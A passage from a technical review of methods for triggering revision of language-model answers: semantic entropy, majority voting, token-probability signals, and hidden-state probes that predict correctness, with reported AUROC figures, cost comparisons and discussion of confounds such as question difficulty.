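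The formula varies between papers. Kuhn and colleagues estimated the entropy as the unweighted average of −log P(C_i) over the groups. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this gives 1.34 instead of 0.90. A threshold copied from one implementation to another may therefore flag a very different number of answers.

Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of models and question sets, with answers about a sentence long. The average was 0.691 for entropy without the grouping step and 0.698 for P(True). Counting the groups also does fairly well. In Kuhn and colleagues' test of a 30-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, ten samples formed 3.9 groups on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. The count alone had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The difference was larger on CoQA, where the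 count had 0.66 and semantic entropy had 0.77.

Longer texts need more steps because two biographies of the same person may agree on some facts and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and, for each claim, write questions that it would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and each claim's score was the average semantic entropy across its questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were true, but it required many extra calls per paragraph.

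### What disagreement between samples can miss

The grouping step makes mistakes. When asked about the launch of BSkyB's digital television service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The entailment test put these in different groups, so the semantic entropy was high even though the answers were compatible. In an example from *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024), two accurate accounts of what happens to heated ice failed the test because they presented the information in a different order. That paper proposes measuring the average similarity of the answers' embeddings (numerical vectors that represent meaning) instead of grouping the answers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) keeps the groups but forms them by distance between embeddings. It's not obvious that this groups answers better than entailment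 does. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with a person's and found that entailment and embedding methods all agreed with the person on roughly 80% to 90% of pairs of answers.

Ten samples are also too few to reliably include unlikely answers. An alternative answer with a probability of 5% will be missing from 60% of sets of ten, and the system will then underestimate the uncertainty in the model's probabilities.

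Drawing more samples doesn't help detect an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect wrong answers that change with the random seed, which they call confabulations. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name one mutation of a protein in one run and a different mutation in the next. A firmly learned error, such as the wrong treaty date, has a semantic entropy of 0, which limits how many wrong answers a trigger based on semantic entropy can catch. If 40% of a model's wrong answers have an entropy of 0, no threshold can catch more than 60% of the wrong answers unless it sends every answer to revision.

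High semantic entropy can also be misleading, because it can result from either ignorance or a question with many good answers. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name one of the 74 composite integers between 1 and 100. A model that picks freely among them will probably give nearly ten different answers in ten samples, with a semantic entropy close to the maximum, and all of them will be right. Requests for a title, an example or a plan also have many good answers. With a trigger based on disagreement, the model would revise these answers most often, even though they have no error to correct and revision could make them worse.

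Semantic entropy is also poorly suited to triggering revision because it measures uncertainty about the question rather than about the initial answer. If ten sampled answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the entropy is 0.90 nats whether the initial answer belongs to the group of six or the group of one, though it surely deserves more suspicion in the second case. The share of samples that agree with the initial answer would capture this difference, and it can be computed from the same groups.

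### The majority vote as a rival

A system that has sampled and grouped ten answers can also return the answer from the largest group. This method, called majority voting or self-consistency, needs no revision or threshold and adds almost no computation once the answers are grouped. An evaluation of a trigger based on semantic entropy should therefore compare the resulting accuracy with that of the majority vote as well as that of the initial answer.

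Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly at the first attempt. Revising the answers with high semantic entropy raises this to 74%, but voting among the same samples would have raised it to 75%. The system has then used extra computation on revisions and ended up a point lower than it would have by voting. Published AUROC figures don't show whether revision would beat voting in practice. Farquhar and colleagues, for instance, measure how well semantic entropy predicts errors in a single low-temperature answer, and a vote might have corrected many of the errors it detects.

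The fairest way to use both voting and entropy is to vote first, then use entropy to choose which winning answers to revise. The gate's calculation must then use the repair and harm rates for revisions of voted answers. These may be less favourable than the rates for initial answers, because the vote has already removed errors that most other samples contradict. Some errors will remain for revision to fix, because voting fails when the right answer is in the minority and can't correct a mistake that all ten samples share. Voting also can't settle open questions, where there is no majority answer.

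### Predicting semantic entropy from one hidden state

Sampling answers takes a lot of computation, and a probe can avoid most of it. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers to predict, from the hidden state of a single answer, whether its semantic entropy would be high or low.

To build the training data, they had the model answer each question once with greedy decoding and stored the hidden state at one layer and one token position. Then they sampled ten more answers at T = 1 and computed their semantic entropy. They split the entropy values into high and low at the threshold that made each group as uniform as possible, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state. Nobody had to mark answers as right or wrong. After training, the probe needs only the hidden state, which the model computes anyway.

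The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They did almost as well using the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. One check suggests that they respond to uncertainty rather than to the style of the question. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data had no such passages. The evidence is weaker on the biomedical question set BioASQ, where a probe could score well just by recognising yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings.

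Detecting wrong answers is the more relevant test for a probe used as a revision trigger. On question sets absent from training, semantic entropy probes beat probes trained directly on correctness by 2 to 10.5 AUROC points, depending on the model and answer length. On familiar question sets, the two performed about equally. Neither matched semantic entropy computed from actual samples. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in a model's hidden states than correctness because uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the world. Even a perfect semantic entropy probe would therefore give a low uncertainty score to an error that the model always repeats.

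Because a probe can score any token at any layer, other detectors can also use it as a component. *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) uses such probes to track how a model combines retrieved documents with what it learned in training, and reports accuracy 3% to 10% higher than an earlier detector that compared word probabilities.

### How the signals compare in recent tests

No signal is best in every setting, and answer length explains a good part of the variation. The table gives average AUROCs for error detection in Seifi and colleagues' tests on image questions. Kernel language entropy is related to semantic entropy but uses graded similarities between answers instead of all-or-nothing groups.

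| Signal | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Peak token entropy, T = 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Peak token entropy, T = 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy, 5 samples | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy, 10 samples | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

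On short answers, token entropy at T = 1 does nearly as well as the best sampling method. Sampled short answers often match word for word. Multiple-choice answers formed only 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average, so many questions got a semantic entropy of 0. In long answers, correctness depends on many claims, and no single token's entropy is very informative. P(True) improved with model size. On long answers, its AUROC was 0.76 among models with 26 to 72 billion parameters, compared with 0.72 for kernel language entropy. The sentence and long-answer tests are small, with 60 to 218 questions each, and text-only models may behave differently.

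Seifi and colleagues also tried choosing the signal by answer length, using token entropy at T = 1 for short answers and P(True) for the rest. This matched kernel language entropy's overall AUROC of 0.74 with a fraction of the computation. Even so, to keep errors to 20% of the answers given, an operator would have to withhold answers to more than half of the questions. If the signal ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, the operator could answer about three-quarters of the questions at that error rate, given the models' average accuracy of 61%.

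Tests on text show a smaller advantage for semantic entropy than the *Nature* results did. In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues compared it with length-normalised entropy, which doesn't group answers by meaning. They tested six Qwen and Llama models on four question-answering sets. Length-normalised entropy had the higher AUROC in 15 of the 24 comparisons, and the difference never exceeded three points. Much of the discrepancy with the *Nature* results may be because Farquhar and colleagues asked for full sentences, which can vary more in wording. On GSM8K, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 for Qwen-7B and 0.60 for Llama-8B.

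*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. On TriviaQA, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.71, semantic entropy 0.70, mean token entropy 0.69, P(True) 0.65 and stated confidence 0.58. On GSM8K, where the model had to give a number without showing its working, semantic entropy fell to 0.46 and mean token entropy to 0.38. The model solved very few of these problems, so the estimates are imprecise, but they give no reason to use either signal there. Two methods based on the similarity of sampled answers ranked highest on average across seven measures of quality and the Qwen and Llama models, followed by the plain probability of the whole answer, which needs no samples.

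The number of tokens in an answer can predict errors better than all of these measures. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports results for Llama-2-13B-Chat on four tasks. Token count had AUROCs of 0.75, 0.59, 0.50 and 0.87, semantic entropy had 0.48, 0.59, 0.58 and 0.51, and mean token entropy had 0.51, 0.55, 0.59 and 0.26. On the last task, wrong answers tended to have lower mean token entropy than right ones, so a trigger that revised high-entropy answers would have revised mostly right ones. Detecting this would have required marked answers from that task.

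The evidence for sampling is stronger in models that process audio. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) found that semantic entropy and P(True) generally beat token-level entropy on tests of understanding and reasoning, though the ranking of the methods was less stable on tests of trustworthiness.

Signals with these AUROCs would produce fairly modest gains from revision. In the BoolQ example, the gate flagged 70% of Llama's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, for a net gain of 54 answers out of 3,270. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, that gate would need a signal with an AUROC of about 0.83. At the same 20% false-alarm rate, a signal with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch 54% of the wrong answers and gain about 35, and one with an AUROC of 0.60 would catch 31% and gain about 7. All three gains still assume that flagged answers respond to revision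 like the others.

### What each signal costs

In the next table, one generated answer counts as 1 unit. The last column includes revising a quarter of the answers, assuming that a review and a revised answer together count as 2 units.

| Signal | Work beyond the initial answer | Cost per answer | With 25% revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy, same run | Arithmetic only | 1 | 1.5 |
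| Stated confidence | A few more tokens | About 1 | About 1.5 |
| Semantic entropy probe | One small calculation | About 1 | About 1.5 |
| P(True), without extra samples | One pass over question and answer | Up to 2 | Up to 2.5 |
| Token entropy at T = 1 | A second answer | 2 | 2.5 |
| Semantic entropy or vote, 5 samples | Five answers, plus grouping | 6 | 6.5 |
| Semantic entropy or vote, 10 samples | Ten answers, plus grouping | 11 | 11.5 |

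The probe's figure excludes training, which takes ten samples per training question. Farquhar and colleagues' comparison uses a version of P(True) with sampled answers in the prompt, which takes at least as much compute as semantic entropy. Stated confidence takes more compute if the model reasons before giving a number.

Running times depend on the software too. Bu and colleagues report that a sampling method took about 25 hours on some question sets, compared with one hour for their own method, which measures how quickly the hidden states settle from layer to layer in a single run. The sampling method drew only five samples per question, so much of the 25-fold difference came from other processing. An operator with spare hardware can draw samples in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't lower the cost.

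Revising every answer would take 3 units under the same assumptions. A trigger that needs ten samples takes almost four times as much, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents harm or helps choose better answers. Using signals from the initial run takes half as much as revising everything, so even a mediocre signal may be worthwhile if it avoids most of the harm.

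## Training a probe on hidden states to predict correctness

A trigger built on token probabilities or sampled answers relies on uncertain answers being wrong. A probe is trained on answers already marked right or wrong, so it doesn't need that assumption. However, it may learn to detect something that only correlates with correctness, such as how easy the question is.

### The procedure

The developer runs the model on questions with known answers and saves the text and the hidden states. The developer then labels each answer y = 1 if it is right and y = 0 if it is wrong, by comparing it with the key or, if it is a program, by running the tests. Labeling errors can go unnoticed. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that 60.6% of a small model's GSM8K answers counted as correct when the model could write at most 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2%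 of the answers that Kirin's program could read were correct. Many of the answers originally labeled wrong had therefore been cut off by the token limit.

Next the developer chooses which hidden state to use. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, has 36 layers, so a 200-token answer produces 7,200 hidden states of 2,560 numbers each. Most probes use only one of them. It may come from the last token of the question, the last token of the reply, or the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. A probe at the end of the question can flag a likely error before the model generates an answer, but its prediction cannot depend on which answer the model then gives. Hidden states from the middle layers upwards usually work best.

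The standard probe is a logistic regression. From a hidden state h it estimates the probability that the answer is right as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w · h multiplies each number in h by its own weight and adds up the results. Training picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−Σ_n [y_n × log p_n + (1 − y_n) × log(1 − p_n)] + λ × Σ_i w_i²

The first sum grows when the probe assigns a low probability to a right answer or a high probability to a wrong one. The second term, regularisation, penalises large weights, and the developer sets its strength λ. With 2,560 weights and a few hundred examples, an unpenalised probe can separate the two classes perfectly even if the labels are random, in which case what it learns is useless for new answers. Many developers also compress the hidden states first, keeping only the directions along which the states vary most.

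Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and training gives w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = 0.4. An answer with the hidden state (1.0, −0.6) scores 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 2.2, so p is 0.90. An answer with (−0.8, 0.6) scores −1.2 − 0.3 + 0.4 = −1.1, so p is 0.25. If these were Llama's answers on BoolQ, where the break-even value is 0.87, the model would keep the first answer and revise the second.

The developer then tests the probe on questions not used in training. If answers to the same question appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can score well by recognising the question, an error that Kirin says inflated results in his earlier work. Choosing the layer by its test score also inflates that score, so the developer has to choose it using only the training questions.

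### Where in the reply the signal is strongest

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported that a model's hidden states after it processes a statement are highly predictive of whether the statement is true. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, found that the hidden states of LLaMA models differ between genuine and fabricated answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, came closer to ordinary use by letting four models reply freely to questions from ten datasets, and compared probes at different tokens. The table gives AUROCs for the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

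| Signal | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe, last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

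On Mistral's TriviaQA answers, a probe at the end of the reply did worse than the lowest token score, which needs no training. Moving the probe to the exact answer raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for Llama on BoolQ, with the same 20% false-alarm rate, that improvement would raise a gate's net gain from about 26 answers to about 58. However, the system has to find the exact answer first, and Orgad and colleagues prompted a language model to extract it. The token right after the exact answer worked about as well, and Kumaran and colleagues also use that position.

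A probe might also catch the errors that a model repeats every time, which semantic entropy misses. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognise each pattern. The probes were good at recognising questions with many different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but only somewhat better than guessing at recognising questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). This suggests that hidden states contain only a weak signal of firmly learned errors.

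In another experiment, the correctness probe picked one of the 30 answers to each question. Its pick was often more accurate than the majority vote, by the widest margin on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. On some groups of questions, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points. Because the probe was comparing answers to the same question, it cannot have succeeded by recognising easy questions.

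### Predicting the result before the model writes

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B and trained a probe on the model's hidden state at the last token of each prompt. The probe predicted whether the program would pass its tests with a mean AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits of the tasks. Di Cicco used each split's training set to choose the layer, and the choice varied among the top eight layers.

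Prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. To remove its influence, Di Cicco fitted a straight line from prompt length to each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, subtracted the fitted values, and retrained the probe on what was left. The AUROC fell only to 0.842. More flexible models of prompt length did no better than 0.657, so length explains little of the result. Task difficulty could explain much more, because the tasks range from easy to hard and a probe that detected hard tasks would pass this check.

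This probe would be of little use for triggering revision, because the model rarely fixed its own failed programs. It failed 266 tasks on the first attempt. When given its program and the error message, it fixed 14 of them on the next try and 20 within four tries. Even a perfect trigger that allowed one revision would have raised the pass rate only from 40.1% to 43.2%.

A probe at the end of the question can also work on factual questions. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used an even simpler method than logistic regression. They averaged the hidden states of questions the model answered correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and scored a new question by its position along the line between the two averages:

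score = (h − m) · w / |w|, with w = μ_right − μ_wrong

where m is the midpoint of the two averages. They trained the probe on TriviaQA only and tested it on six question sets, with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a numerical representation of the question's text from a separate model, and they asked each model to state its confidence. These are average AUROCs over the six models.

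| Predictor | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Simple sums | Olympic medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Question text only | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The text classifier did slightly better than the probe on TriviaQA itself, so the probe's 0.78 there doesn't show that it uses anything beyond the question's wording. The evidence that it does comes from the other datasets, where the text classifier lost most of its accuracy and the probe kept much more. Training the probe on about 160 marked answers gave robust results, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540.

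The probe that failed on GSM8K was trained on trivia questions, where the model either recalls a fact or doesn't. On GSM8K, it had to predict the outcome of several steps of working before the model had begun them. Probes trained on mathematics and applied partway through the working do much better, so hidden states do carry some signal about mathematical correctness.

### Reading the working of a reasoning model

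Reasoning models often reach an answer and then reconsider it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split the reasoning of six open-weight models wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the intermediate answer from each piece and judged whether it was correct. The probe predicted this judgement from the top layer's hidden state at the end of the piece. Zhang and colleagues also tried probes with an extra layer, but in many cases a linear probe worked best.

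The probes' AUROCs exceeded 0.7 on mathematics, and one model's probe exceeded 0.9 on AIME, a competition for strong school students, though on only 25 problems. The probes did less well on logic puzzles. Their probabilities were also well calibrated, with an average gap between predicted and actual success rates of 0.10 or less in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. A probe on the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B did much worse than one on a reasoning model built from the same base, which suggests that training on long chains of reasoning strengthens the signal.

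Zhang and colleagues used the probe to stop a model's reasoning at the first intermediate answer whose predicted probability of being correct was above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a model wrote 19% fewer tokens and its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6%. With 0.85, it wrote 24% fewer and accuracy fell to 88.2%. Stopping every problem after a fixed number of attempts was up to five points less accurate for the same number of tokens. These savings don't prove that the probe distinguishes correct attempts from incorrect ones, because a score that measured only difficulty could also save tokens by stopping early on easy problems.

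In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) argue that a single hidden state leaves out most of the evidence. Their detector, Gnosis, takes the top layer's hidden states across the whole text, along with the attention maps, which record how strongly each token drew on earlier ones. It compresses both to a fixed size and passes them through a small network of about 5 million parameters. They trained it on about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions, with answers marked automatically. For the largest model they tested, generating the answers and training the detector cost about $25. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3 1.7B's answers. The final-token probe follows Zhang and colleagues' design.

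| Predictor | Competition maths | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Probe on the final answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Separate 8-billion-parameter judge | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions that Gnosis was not trained on, the ordinary probe did worse than token entropy. Attention maps helped most on answers with long working and added little on trivia. Gnosis does not always beat models acting as judges. When scoring answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B to competition mathematics problems, Gnosis reached 0.85 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.92.

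### What a probe may be measuring instead

Most of these AUROCs compare answers to different questions, so a probe can earn a high one by detecting which questions are hard. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for the effect. AUROC counts pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If a share λ of these pairs belong to the same question, then

AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

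A score that depends only on the question ties on every pair of answers to the same question, so its within-question AUROC is 0.5. Its overall AUROC can still be high. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an easy question and gets nine right, then makes ten at a hard question and gets one right. The 10 right and 10 wrong answers form 100 right-wrong pairs, 18 of them within a question. A score that is high for the easy question and low for the hard one ranks the right answer higher in 81 of the other 82 pairs. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.90, even though it cannot distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question. In a test with one answer per question, the share of within-question pairs, λ, is zero, and the AUROC alone cannot show that a probe measures more than difficulty.

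Bulut scored each of 192,000 public DeepSeek-R1 solutions by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. These scores predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873, without using the solution itself. Bulut then rebuilt a published probe on hidden states from the start of the reasoning. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among solutions to the same problem, about the same as guessing.

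A probe that measures only question difficulty can still be used to trigger revision, since answers to hard questions are more often wrong. But it would give the revised answer the same score as the initial one, so it could not help the system choose between them or decide when to stop revising. A classifier that sees only the question might work equally well as a trigger, without access to hidden states. The probe would also flag answers to the hardest questions, where revision may fix the fewest mistakes.

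A question's topic and date can confound a probe in a similar way. If a test mixes well-known facts with events after the model's training ended, a probe can succeed by detecting a recent year in the question. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, added obscure older facts to break the link between date and correctness, and compared each probe with classifiers given only the question's wording, subject and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by 2.4 percentage points over the best of these classifiers, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, tested on TriviaQA and the similar dataset PopQA, they added 21 to 25 points. Kazei notes that Llama 3 was trained to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and that the Qwen and Gemma reports describe no such step. How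 much a probe adds seems to depend on the model, so a developer has to measure it for each one.

Retraining the probe on shuffled labels is another check that takes little compute, and it can test whether the probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's working will let the model answer directly. States from earlier positions in the working succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link between states and labels. Probes trained on the real labels had AUROCs 0.26 to 0.28 higher on average than those trained on the shuffled labels, so position alone does not explain their results.

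A probe's scores can also drift over a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.85 for first answers to questions outside the training data. On Qwen2.5-7B, the scores of answers that stayed wrong rose at later turns, even when the answer did not change. The evidence from Mistral and Phi-4 is weaker because scores from many probes trained on shuffled labels rose as much. If the drift is real, a threshold chosen on first answers will let some wrong revised answers through.

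### A worked control: predicting before any answer appears

The text may also contain the answer before the probe is supposed to predict it. Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters, on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model runs its 48 layers four times for every token. In an early version, the probe used everything before the line marked "final answer". An audit found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been checking a finished answer.

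Kirin therefore ran a new test on 599 puzzles. The probe received only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of working, and Kirin excluded answers in which a detector found a conclusion by that point. The hidden states predicted the eventual result with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the comparison predictor.

That comparison is weak because it uses only the average and lowest log-probability of the same 48 tokens, and in the sample answer Kirin prints, the opening mostly restates the puzzle's facts. The result shows that token confidence is nearly useless so early in the working, but it doesn't show that the hidden states contain anything special. Other predictors came much closer to the probe on the same answers.

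| What the predictor uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| Word counts from the prompt and the 48 tokens | 0.641 |
| Number of proof steps and prompt length | 0.686 |
| Hidden states | 0.758 |
| A language model fine-tuned on the same text | 0.770 |

The last figure fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each answer by its first stated conclusion instead of its last, and a second fine-tuned model reached only 0.552.

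Kirin then tested difficulty directly on 1,164 new puzzles. Log-probabilities and six facts about the puzzle together scored 0.681, and the hidden states scored 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the interval for the improvement, −0.006 to 0.109, includes zero.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle rules out difficulty as an explanation for the probe's scores. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 such pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the log-probabilities and puzzle facts. The probe therefore detected something about the attempt itself. Kirin's later checks suggest that it detected how soon the attempt reached a conclusion, which tended to be earlier in wrong answers. Over a larger set of pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer finished first and 52% otherwise. Word counts from the same 48 tokens picked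 the right answer about as often as the probe, so the signs of haste were visible in the text.

The effect may not be general. The probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and in 57% on a related model, and neither result is distinguishable from chance. The early probe's advantage is that it is available sooner, since it added nothing measurable once Kirin had four finished answers and a measure of how far they agreed.

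### New tasks and new models

A deployed trigger will receive questions unlike those in its training set. Zhang and colleagues trained probes for one reasoning model on three datasets and measured each probe's AUROC on the other datasets.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

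The probe trained on logic puzzles ranked AIME answers well, at 0.81, but its probabilities were off by 0.31 on average, so comparing them with a break-even value would send the wrong share of answers to revision. With a few marked answers from the new task, the developer could refit the probabilities and keep the same probe.

Orgad and colleagues are more pessimistic. Across their ten datasets, most probes still scored above 0.5 on unfamiliar tasks, but they rarely beat token scores, which need no training. Clear exceptions occurred between tasks that require the same skill, such as recalling facts. Their measure also counts an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 because it ignores the direction of the relationship. That is reasonable for studying what a model encodes, but a trigger with an AUROC of 0.3 would mostly revise correct answers. Kazei's results differ by model here too. Llama 3.2 3B's probe kept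 about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label when it moved between question sets, while transfer collapsed for Qwen and Gemma. On unfamiliar question sets, the semantic entropy probes that Kossen and colleagues trained may be the safer choice.

A probe can transfer between closely related models, but not to an unrelated model, whose hidden states encode information differently. Kirin's probes for ranking finished answers worked almost as well on other versions of the same model. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained Gnosis on Qwen3 1.7B and tested it on math answers from the 4-billion-parameter version. It scored 0.93, while a detector trained on the larger model scored 0.96. Gnosis transferred less well between models that write in different styles, such as a reasoning model and an ordinary chat model.

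### Doing without marked answers

Chain-of-Embedding needs neither marks nor training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the hidden states over all tokens of an answer, separately for each layer. This gives a path of vectors from h_0, at the input, to h_L, at the top layer. For each step along the path they measure the distance M and the angle A between neighbouring vectors, and divide each by its value for the whole path:

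score = (1/L) × Σ_l [M(h_l, h_(l+1)) / M(h_0, h_L) − A(h_l, h_(l+1)) / A(h_0, h_L)]

In their data, the hidden states for right answers followed a less direct path from input to output but turned through smaller angles, so a high score suggests a right answer. A second version treats each step as a complex number with length M and angle A, averages these numbers, and uses the length of the average as the score. This makes the score less sensitive to a single extreme value.

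Across seven models, the second version had average AUROCs of 0.75 on mathematics and about 0.64 on reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension, compared with 0.66 and 0.55 to 0.59 for token entropy. But the first version scored only 0.38 for one Qwen model on mathematics, so a trigger based on it would have tended to revise correct answers before wrong ones. In practice, a trigger therefore needs some answers labeled as correct or incorrect, even with this method.

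Ghasemabadi and Niu retested both versions on newer models, where both performed much worse. On TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, the AUROCs were between 0.52 and 0.60 for three Qwen3 models, and token entropy did better in every case. Without labeled answers, token entropy is therefore the better starting point for triggering revision in models like these.

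## Predicting whether a revision will succeed

A correctness probe estimates whether an answer is wrong, but not whether the model can fix it. An ideal trigger would therefore predict the effect of revising each answer.

Let x stand for whatever the system knows before it revises. The expected effect of revising is

Δ(x) = P(repair | x) − P(harm | x) = (1 − p) × r(x) − p × h(x)

where p is again the probability that the initial answer is right, and r(x) and h(x) are the repair and harm rates for this particular answer. The answer's repair rate r(x) is its correctability. This is the break-even rule with rates that vary from answer to answer.

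### When a correctness signal is enough

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved an equivalent rule for cascades, in which one model answers first and passes some inputs to a second model that uses more compute. The best rule is to pass an input on when the expected gain, the second model's chance of being right minus the first's, exceeds the penalty for using the second model. The first model's confidence alone works just as well if ranking inputs from least to most confident also ranks them from largest to smallest expected gain. This happens, for example, when the second model is equally likely to be right on every input, because the gain is then a constant minus the first model's chance of being right.

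If the repair rate r and the harm rate h are the same for every answer, the expected effect of revising an answer is r − p × (r + h), where p is the probability that the answer is already correct. This falls steadily as p rises, so the answers most likely to be wrong are the best ones to revise. This ranking becomes unreliable when the rates vary a lot between answers. Suppose one answer has p = 0.3, but the model is weak on the subject, so r is 5% and h is 30%. Revising it loses 0.055 right answers on average. Another answer has p = 0.6, but any error would be easy for the model to fix, so r is 60% and h is 5%. Revising that one gains 0.21 right answers on average. A correctness signal would choose the first answer for revision before the second because its p is lower.

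Jitkrittum and colleagues produced failures of this kind with image classifiers. When they trained the second model mostly on pictures of dogs, a rule based on the first model's confidence also sent it other pictures, which it classified poorly. A small network trained to predict the difference in correctness between the two models learned to send only the dog pictures. This network had little advantage over the confidence rule when the second model was trained on every kind of picture.

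If a signal identified wrong answers perfectly, as the answer key did for Huang and colleagues, a trigger could get the most accuracy from revision by revising every wrong answer, without predicting which revisions would succeed. Failed revisions would only waste computation. Predicting the effect of revision can raise accuracy only because real correctness signals make mistakes, and it helps most if those mistakes fall on answers that revision would change.

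*ScopeMem* (2026) adds a learned prefix to the input of a model that operates software through its screen, and counts the wrong actions that the prefix corrects and the right actions that it makes wrong. The model's confidence separated these two groups with an AUROC of only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so it was almost useless for telling which of these actions were wrong before the prefix was added. *iMAD* (2025), a method for deciding when several models should debate an answer, trains its trigger to flag answers that are probably wrong but correctable. It assumes that debate will rarely fix confident errors, which often come from coherent but flawed reasoning.

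### What the model computes after it answers

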